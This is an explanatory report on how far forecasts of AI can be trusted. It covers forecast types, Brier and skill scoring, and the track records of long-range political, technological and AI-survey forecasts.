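# How far ahead forecasts of AI can be trusted, and how scenario writers handle the uncertainty

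## What forecasts, projections and scenarios claim, and how they are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow for work, security and politics. Company heads, academics, professional forecasters and government offices make them, looking ahead anywhere from a few months to several decades. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026 *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, described five worlds that policymakers might face at the end of the decade.

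A forecast's lead time is the time between when it is made and when it can be checked. Amodei's forecast had a lead time of at most six months, so the result was known quickly. A forecast made in late 2026 about 2032 has a lead time of about six years, and governments and companies that want to act on it have to decide how far to trust it long before they can check it. How far they should trust it depends partly on what kind of claim it is.

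### One subject, four kinds of claim

Take a single subject, AI writing most of the world's new software by 2032. (All the numbers attached to it below are invented.)

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, such as "There is a 55% chance that AI will write more than half of new code by the end of 2032." Neither outcome would prove this forecast wrong, because a single event can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Forecasts between those extremes have to be scored alongside others.

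A projection is a claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, if AI writes 30% of new code in 2026 and its share grows by four percentage points a year, the share will be 54% in 2032. The IPCC's *Annex VII*, the glossary of the UN climate panel's scientific assessment, likewise defines projections as depending on assumptions that may or may not come true. Our projection is wrong if the arithmetic is wrong, or if both assumptions hold and the share still isn't 54% in 2032. The second failure is impossible with a sum this simple, but it is the interesting one with a large economic model. If growth slows to two points a year, the projection is still correct but no longer useful. People often move from projecting to forecasting without noticing. Under IPBES's *prediction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, a projection becomes a forecast once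 someone calls it "most likely".

A single-path scenario is one detailed, dated story. For example, it might say that a large bank lets AI agents rewrite its payment system in spring 2029, its rivals follow by autumn, an outage in 2030 leads to a licensing law, and machines write most new code by 2032. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it is a weak criticism that events went differently. What counts as failure depends on what the writers claimed. If they only wanted to show how one event could lead to another, the story fails when a step could not happen or nobody in the story would have a reason to take it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its story as one of many possible futures but also gives predictive accuracy as a goal, so readers are entitled to check its dates.

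A scenario set is several contrasting futures for readers to consider together, usually without probabilities. A set about AI and programming might include one future in which progress stalls and programmers keep most of the work, one in which AI writes most code while people check it, and one in which AI both writes and checks. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC's climate synthesis report defines a scenario as a plausible description built on consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A set fails if the actual future lies outside all its scenarios, especially if that future ruins a plan that looked safe in every one. This test is hard to apply. The Government Office for Science left the likelihood of its five futures out of scope and expects the real one to contain elements of each, so it is not obvious what sort of 2030 would count as a miss.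 It also assumed that the UK government would not intervene through policy, but its own readers may well make that assumption false.

Conditional forecasts are a hybrid that causes a lot of confusion. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met: "If no government or company slows development, there is a 75% chance that AI will write most new code by the end of 2032." If one does slow development, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. To convert it to a plain forecast, a reader also needs the chance of no slowdown and the chance that AI writes most new code despite a slowdown. If these are 60% and 25%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, or 55%. Quoting the 75% without the "if" would then overstate the overall chance by 20 percentage points.

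### Deciding what happened

Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether the predicted event occurred. Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, for making that decision. Old forecasts often lack them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed the record of long-range forecasting, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else would count.

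About seven months after his March 2025 forecast, Amodei told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic, then added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. The AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines (those that programmers accept into a shared code base) across the whole company, and about 90% on a minority of teams. It put the company-wide share nearer 90% than 50% if one counted all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on private conversations. If they are right, the forecast is true or false for Anthropic depending on how the code is counted.

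The wider reading, that Amodei meant all code everywhere, is worse still. ITPro, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere nearly to becoming a reality*, judged that the forecast had not come true but conceded that AI's share of code across industries would be extremely hard to measure. By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", Fortune (2026) reported, though it is unclear from the remark which code he was counting. Amodei had also said that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. Because he said "may", almost no outcome could count against him.

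Some forecasting questions can't be settled and are annulled, which means that nobody who answered them gets a score. On Metaculus, a website where people post and answer forecasting questions, a user called LordNPython (2023) asked when a free AI available to anyone would be able to write working programs at least 50,000 lines long. The question was annulled a year later, after 38 people had made forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8%.

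A workable criterion might be that more than half of the lines merged during 2032 into ten named open-source projects carry a label showing that an AI system wrote them. A stranger could check that, but it is much narrower than "most of the world's software", because making a claim checkable usually means narrowing it.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, forecasters can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either quality without the other. For example, someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination.

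*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the standard score for probability forecasts, describes the opposite case. It examined 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time; when it was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high numbers were far too high. A user who knew this could correct for it by reading "90%" as "50%", but no such correction would help if a forecaster gave the same number every day.

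The Brier score rolls both qualities into one number, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns exactly 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large.)

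Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$, their expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is smallest, and therefore best, when $p = q$, so announcing any other number worsens their score on average. Brier wanted a scoring scheme that would not tempt forecasters to play the system, and he warned in particular against probabilities of zero or one that the forecaster's skill does not justify.

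The table shows how such overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. The two invented forecasters favor the same answer on each of the five questions, and that answer is right on four.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Confident | Cautious | Happened? | Squared error, confident | Squared error, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most new code at one large bank | 95% | 80% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
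| AI writes most of a new phone operating system | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A government bans AI-written code in power stations | 5% | 20% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| AI writes most new code in ten open-source projects | 95% | 60% | No | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| A large software firm stops hiring junior programmers | 5% | 30% | No | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | | **0.1825** | **0.124** |

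The confident forecaster loses because of one row. A miss at 95% costs 0.9025, as much as 361 successes at 95%.

Is 0.124 any good, though? That depends on how hard the questions were. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster can pile up correct answers by sticking to easy claims, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Hence the need for a baseline, a simple rival method such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which a forecaster must beat to show skill. The skill score measures the improvement:

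$$\text{Skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only equals the baseline gets 0, and a negative score means that the baseline did better. If the baseline is 50% on everything, the cautious forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.124/0.25, or about 0.50, and the confident one's is 0.27. Suppose instead that the baseline is a crude rule for extending recent trends, which would have given 80% to the two events that happened, 50% to the open-source one and 20% to the other two. Its Brier score is 0.082, so the cautious forecaster's skill falls to −0.51 and the confident one's to −1.23. Because the choice of baseline can change the result this much, a skill score is close to meaningless unless the baseline is named.

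Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast about 1,500 events in the news in late 2025. The best model they compared, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134. About 29% of the events happened, so a baseline forecast of 29% for every event would have scored about 0.21. The model's skill against that baseline was roughly 0.35. The lead times were about ten weeks at most.

### Why the most likely year can come long before the median

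Many AI forecasts are about a date, and a forecaster who is unsure of the date needs to spread probabilities over a range of years. The spread below is also invented, and it is consistent with the 55% forecast for 2032.

| Year in which AI first writes most new code | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 13% | 19% |
| 2029 | 10% | 29% |
| 2030 | 9% | 38% |
| 2031 | 9% | 47% |
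| 2032 | 8% | 55% |
| 2033–2037 | 23% | 78% |
| 2038–2047 | 14% | 92% |
| 2048–2077 | 8% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2032. The mean, the average of the years weighted by probability, is about 2035. The three differ because the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates, since the event could be decades away but cannot happen before today. Moving everything in the last row back by fifty years would make the mean four years later without changing the mode or the median. If there is some chance that the event never happens, the mean is undefined, which is a good reason to quote medians.

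So a forecaster can consistently say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that it will more likely than not take until 2031 or later. The year 2028 has a probability of 13%, and the probabilities through the end of 2030 add up to 38%. People still confuse the most likely year with the median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

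### What one result can tell us

Suppose AI does write most new code by the end of 2032, and one forecaster had given this a 70% chance and a rival 60%. The outcome favours the first forecaster by a ratio of 0.7 to 0.6, so a reader who began with even odds on which was better should move only to 54% for the first. After Amodei's miss, Redwood Research estimated that its more sceptical view would have earned it a little over one bit of credit, meaning a shift in the odds of slightly more than a factor of two. The shift is much larger when a very confident forecast misses. If one forecaster gives an event 99%, a rival gives it 50%, and it doesn't happen, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of fifty.

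Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true frequency is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. That gap is small compared with the random variation in scores on a single question, so by a rough calculation it takes around 340 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI in 2032 are not independent. If progress stalls, hundreds of them will resolve the same way, and a forecaster who scores well on all of them may have been right only about the stall.

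A good score on one kind of question also does not carry over to another. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's specialists in checking forecasts, warns that pooling different kinds of forecast can hide differences in how well each performs, and skews the result towards the most common kind. Accuracy also depends on lead time. The IPCC explains that in climate prediction, errors in the starting conditions grow as the forecast runs on, which limits how long it stays useful. AI has no equations like those of the atmosphere, but an error in an assumed growth rate also compounds every year.

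How far to trust a forecaster therefore depends on the kind of claim and how far ahead it looks. Someone who has accurately predicted METR's task horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate) twelve months ahead for several years has earned some trust in their forecast for the next twelve months. That record is much weaker evidence that they will be right about the task horizon in 2032, and weaker still that they will be right about how many programmers will have jobs.

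## How long-range forecasts outside AI have turned out

Hardly anyone has a scored record on AI forecasts that look more than a few years ahead, so most of the evidence about them has to come from other subjects. Researchers have checked old predictions about borders, weapons, populations, economies and inventions, some made more than thirty years ahead. The forecasts mostly beat guesswork, but they did far better on some subjects than on others, and in the best-known case the forecasters were much too confident.

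### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser (2019) made the most determined search for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, but concluded that past exercises taught him little. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written as part of the Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) review mentioned earlier, he complained that optimists and pessimists argue from anecdotes, listing predictions that look prescient or embarrassing to support their side. He looked for systematic studies instead and found a few, including Kott and Perconti's 2018 assessment of forecasts of military technology, but judged that they all shared many of the same faults.

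Many old forecasts are too vague to score. It is hard to check a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, because the internet reached thousands, millions and billions of people in different decades, so the answer depends on what counts as wide. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. But even when a forecast is precise, there may be no good record of what happened. A 1967 forecast was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

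Even when a forecast can be scored, the score may mean little, because forecasters seldom gave probabilities. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 could have been a near-certainty or a hunch, so we can't use it to judge calibration. There is usually no baseline for comparison either. We can check a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, but without a baseline we can't tell whether it took any skill.

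Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had tried very hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts, and the organisers rarely set rival forecasters the same questions. When one method appeared to beat another, it was hard to say why, because researchers had not assigned methods at random and the winning method may have had easier questions. He was also unsure how far these records applied to his employer, Open Philanthropy. Some of its grants depended on whether a stable long-run trend would continue, which is a very different question from which party will hold a majority two elections from now.

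### What Tetlock found at three to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting forecasts himself and waiting to see how they turned out. His project, Expert Political Judgment, covered about 60 countries. Each expert answered questions on four of them, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability to each. With about seventeen questions per country, an expert who answered all of them gave roughly 200 probabilities for the near future and 200 for the more distant future, though not every expert did.

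The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead, but when Tetlock published his book in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book therefore compares short-term forecasts of one or two years with long-term ones that mostly looked three to five years ahead.

Accuracy fell over that range, though by less than many people think. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the gap between specialists' probabilities and how often things happened grew from about 15 percentage points in the short term to about 16 in the long term. Their discrimination, or how well they separated events that happened from those that didn't, fell further. Their forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and about 13% in the long term. The figure for experts from other fields fell from about 14% to 13%, so the specialists' small advantage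 on this measure had disappeared by three to five years out.

Popular accounts of this work are harsher. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, summarised his book as reporting that pundits are no better at prediction than a "dart-throwing chimp". A chimp throwing darts would capture about 0% of the variation. Tetlock has since rejected the summary. He and his later co-authors write that the project did not show that experts were no better than chimps, and that it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. In 2015, however, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner had themselves written that expert accuracy in the study "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser, who had heard the claim before he saw the numbers, found the decline smaller than he had assumed.

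Part of the criticism of experts still holds. Specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields, and on questions about changes of leader, changes of policy or the state of the economy, they had trouble beating a baseline that assumed past frequencies would continue.

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, is less useful here because most of its questions closed within one to six months. But it does include one encouraging result about longer lead times. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as they would have been by guessing, while superforecasters (people the project had picked out for their accuracy) did substantially better. The superforecasters also did roughly as well at 375 days as at 125, though nobody knows whether that would hold at ten years.

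### Twenty-five years ahead

The longest-range forecasts from Expert Political Judgment could first be checked in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts on two slow-changing subjects, nuclear proliferation and national borders, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). On proliferation, forecasters had estimated whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and prove it with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 or 25 years. On borders, they had estimated whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

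Only 13 people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997, 34 people took part, including 11 who counted as nuclear specialists and nine who counted as specialists in borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists or specialists in other subjects, so the "non-experts" in the table below are not ordinary members of the public.

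The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" baseline gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate baseline gives every event a probability equal to the share of such events that later happened. No one could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so this baseline is unfairly hard to beat.

| Subject and lead time | Share of cases that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
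|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores look excellent, mostly because change was rare, so skill scores are a fairer guide. At 25 years, measured against a forecast of "no change", the nuclear experts' skill was about 0.58 and the non-experts' about 0.33. On borders, both groups scored about 0.35. Measured against the base rate, skill on borders falls to about 0.12, while the nuclear experts' skill is still 0.50.

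Forecasts can contain real information 25 years ahead, and expertise helped in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the non-experts. Border specialists gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41%. Errors on borders also grew with lead time about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons.

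Tetlock and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because scientists understand what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change. In 1997 one forecaster reasoned that many states could build the bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them, with South Asia and North Korea as exceptions. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea first tested one in 2006.

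That is impressive, but only those three countries in the study changed their nuclear status. The 12% in the table is five cases out of 42 because Pakistan and North Korea each appear twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. The experts' advantage held up when the researchers counted only the three actual cases as hard questions, but three is very few cases on which to base a theory of long-range forecasting.

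The researchers also chose subjects on which forecasters had a chance of doing well. They wanted events that would happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they acknowledge that they favored the forecasters by asking easy questions about a placid period. But the forecasters had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which led many of them to answer zero. They might have forecast better under better conditions.

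A disaster could also have reversed the ranking. In the 1997 group, experts gave a 5% probability that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. A good record over a quiet 25 years is therefore weak evidence that someone's low probability for a catastrophe is right.

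Many forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates. If a country has a 10% chance of changing its borders in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is $1-(1-0.1)^5$, or about 41%. Forecasters who put the five-year chance at 10% or more generally gave 25-year figures lower than this formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to it. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the errors, especially at 25 years.

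### Forecasts of inventions

Technology forecasts look more comparable to AI forecasts, and the studies of them are larger. Researchers usually collect old predictions and judge which came true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) did this for predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

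The most famous test case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. For his 2002 paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45 of the hundred received an average grade of "Okay" or better, the threshold for passing.

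The four best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed widely about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

It is hard to judge whether 45% is a good result for a lead time of 33 years, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred ideas. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but this could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found a clue to their expectations in a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between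 17% and 83%. If they considered each of the main hundred more likely than that, they must have given each a probability above 83%. Someone who gave all of them 90% would have a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes this to long-running trends in the underlying technology, in which rising capabilities and falling costs let more people experiment, and their work keeps the trend going. Writing about the same book, the economist John Kay observed that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. Extending past trends worked well in only one field, and it was much harder to tell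 which one in 1967 than in 2000.

Later studies used larger samples and examined what makes a forecast accurate. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared about 300 forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the lead time made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 extension of this work for the US defense department, which had similar findings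 about method and lead time.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of only long-range forecasts, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Her team collected 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. They could verify 435 and analysed 423. They found that every method beat uninformed guesses, that forecasts from trends beat expert opinion, and that economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts of more than twenty years were no less accurate than forecasts of ten.

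That last finding is surprising, but the scoring method may partly explain it. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast date. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still pass, and a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine. If errors grow roughly in proportion to lead time, this rule will hide the growth. An AI forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would pass if the event came at any time from 2040 to 2052, which is a very wide window for anyone planning a policy around it.

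Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which produces some odd results. A 1975 forecast described the network of deep-space antennas that would exist in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the network already existed in 1972. The study treated a forecast that fusion would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 the same way, though that forecast predicted no arrival date. Muehlhauser also found the study's "uninformed guess" an unconvincing baseline, which weakens the claim that every method beat it.

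### Two verdicts on the futurists

Careful readers disagree about the record of long-range forecasts. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He relied on grades that the consultancy Arb Research had given to predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a wider group of futurists and judged their record unfavourably.

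Choices about whom to include and how to grade can produce a gap like this even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 30 were clearly wrong and 40 were too vague to settle. A grader who accepts any reading that came true could report up to 70% correct. A grader who discards the vague predictions gets 50%, and one who counts them as failures gets 30%. If 15 of the clearly right predictions were widely expected anyway, a grader who excludes those and the vague ones gets 15 out of 45, or 33%.

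It also matters who grades the forecasts. A futurist writing on the blog Hinesight reported that forecasts by his colleagues and by the editor Ed Cornish were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own. He then reread Albright and found the panel's lower figure sobering. The panel judged different forecasts, so the gap doesn't prove that futurists grade themselves generously, but I would want outside judges to check the 67% and 78% figures before relying on either.

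People differ about what counts as a good record. Getting 45 out of 100 ambitious predictions right over 33 years is respectable if the aim was to list things worth preparing for, but very poor if the forecasters were about 90% sure of each one. Someone deciding whether to trust a confident forecast of AI in the 2040s needs the second standard, because it tests whether stated probabilities are reliable.

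### What stays predictable for decades

Some quantities change little over the period being forecast. Kahn and Wiener thought that large, aggregate trends were much easier to project than unique sequences of events, and gave city planning and demand for recreation as examples of things worth considering far in advance. National borders also change slowly, so "no change" is a reasonable forecast for most of them. That forecast works poorly for AI, whose capabilities change a great deal within the lead times that matter.

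In other cases the steps to an outcome are well understood, as they were for nuclear weapons. For AI, they are only partly understood. Analysts can count chips and power stations and know roughly how long these take to build, but nobody understands as well what it would take to build a machine that can replace a research team.

The strongest reason to expect forecasts of AI to do better than forecasts of, say, new materials is that AI shares computing's long-running trends in capability and cost. It also shares the feedback that Albright described, in which cheaper systems attract more users and developers, who improve the systems further. However, the computing forecasts that the judges rated highest in *The Year 2000* extended things engineers could already build in 1967, such as business computers and communication satellites. Many forecasts of AI in the 2030s start from a measured trend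 and then add a step that nobody has yet shown to be possible, such as AI systems running all AI research without people. Albright's 80% is evidence about the trend but very little evidence about the added step. Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs or economic growth have an even weaker record behind them, since Wise found effects harder to predict than inventions and Mullins found economic forecasts the least accurate of all.

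## How surveys and tournaments on AI have turned out

Forecasts about AI have only a short scored record. Most of it comes from the last ten years, and the longest lead time anyone has scored with much care is about six years. People also quote far older predictions, usually to mock them.

### The famous failures

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Sceptics often conclude that AI researchers have always promised too much too soon, so we should discount today's early dates for human-level AI.

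In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found this case weaker than its reputation. Some of the founders were far too optimistic, but the most extreme quotations are weak evidence. In 1970 a *Life* magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one basic error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of job.

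The failed forecasts are also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. In a well-known collection of individual forecasts that he examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Averaging these groups' forecasts therefore reveals little about what AI researchers in general believed.

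The oldest survey he found has held up better. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists said in 1972 when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two groups were too early, but the third and largest could still be right. Apparently nobody asked them how sure they were, so we can't calculate Brier scores for their forecasts.

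### Six years ahead: the 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and her research project, AI Impacts, asked leading AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and 352 replied. They estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

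In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's forecasts six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a lab to build whatever was feasible, so he scored what the experts had expected within five and a half years. By his count, AI had reached ten milestones, about one more than the experts' probabilities implied. He first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, but he later regraded two milestones, and the corrected version from Rethink Priorities gives 0.21.

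The experts' score of 0.21 beats the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but a forecaster who knew in advance only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore worried that his method was unfair to the experts because it rounded their probabilities down to those they gave for the last date that had passed. Interpolating linearly between the stated dates gives about 0.22, so the rounding doesn't seem to have hurt their score.

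The experts had the overall pace about right. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times closer. They were weaker on which milestones would come first. Text and code came earlier than they expected, and games and robotics came later. Levermore read the forecasts as giving only a 10% chance to six of the ten milestones that AI reached, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Of the seven milestones with a 50% chance, four had not happened: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single unlucky shuffle (the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27), but it suggests that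 the experts knew something about the order.

The result also depends on who grades the milestones. Levermore corrected two of them, changing StarCraft from met to unmet and explaining a computer's moves in a game from unmet to met. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. The other change raised the squared error on a 10% forecast from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the score's whole move from 0.19 to 0.21.

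Other milestones were just as open to argument. A colleague doubted that AI had met the Python milestone, because the model had trained on public code that included sorting algorithms. If Levermore had agreed, the score would have dropped back to 0.19. He also marked the high-school history essay as unmet, because a teacher he found graded two ChatGPT essays as below average. Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted the essay as met in 2023. If Levermore had done the same, his score would have been 0.24.

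A bigger problem with grading after six years is that it can catch forecasts that were too early but gives good marks to those that were far too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In 2023 that forecast earned an almost perfect mark, since AI had not yet done it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, though nobody had formally validated that proof. If even a few of these results stand up, the 50-year forecast was about 40 years too long.

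### The same questions, asked again

Three years after the first survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents again and could match 49 of them to their old answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In 2016, the combined forecast of these 49 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. In 2019, the date was 2076. With only 49 people, a shift that size could be chance. A fresh sample of researchers gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the full 2016 survey.

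Respondents in the new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but they did not expect machines to do everything any sooner. For example, they expected an AI-written bestseller in 2034, while the 2016 respondents had expected one in 2059.

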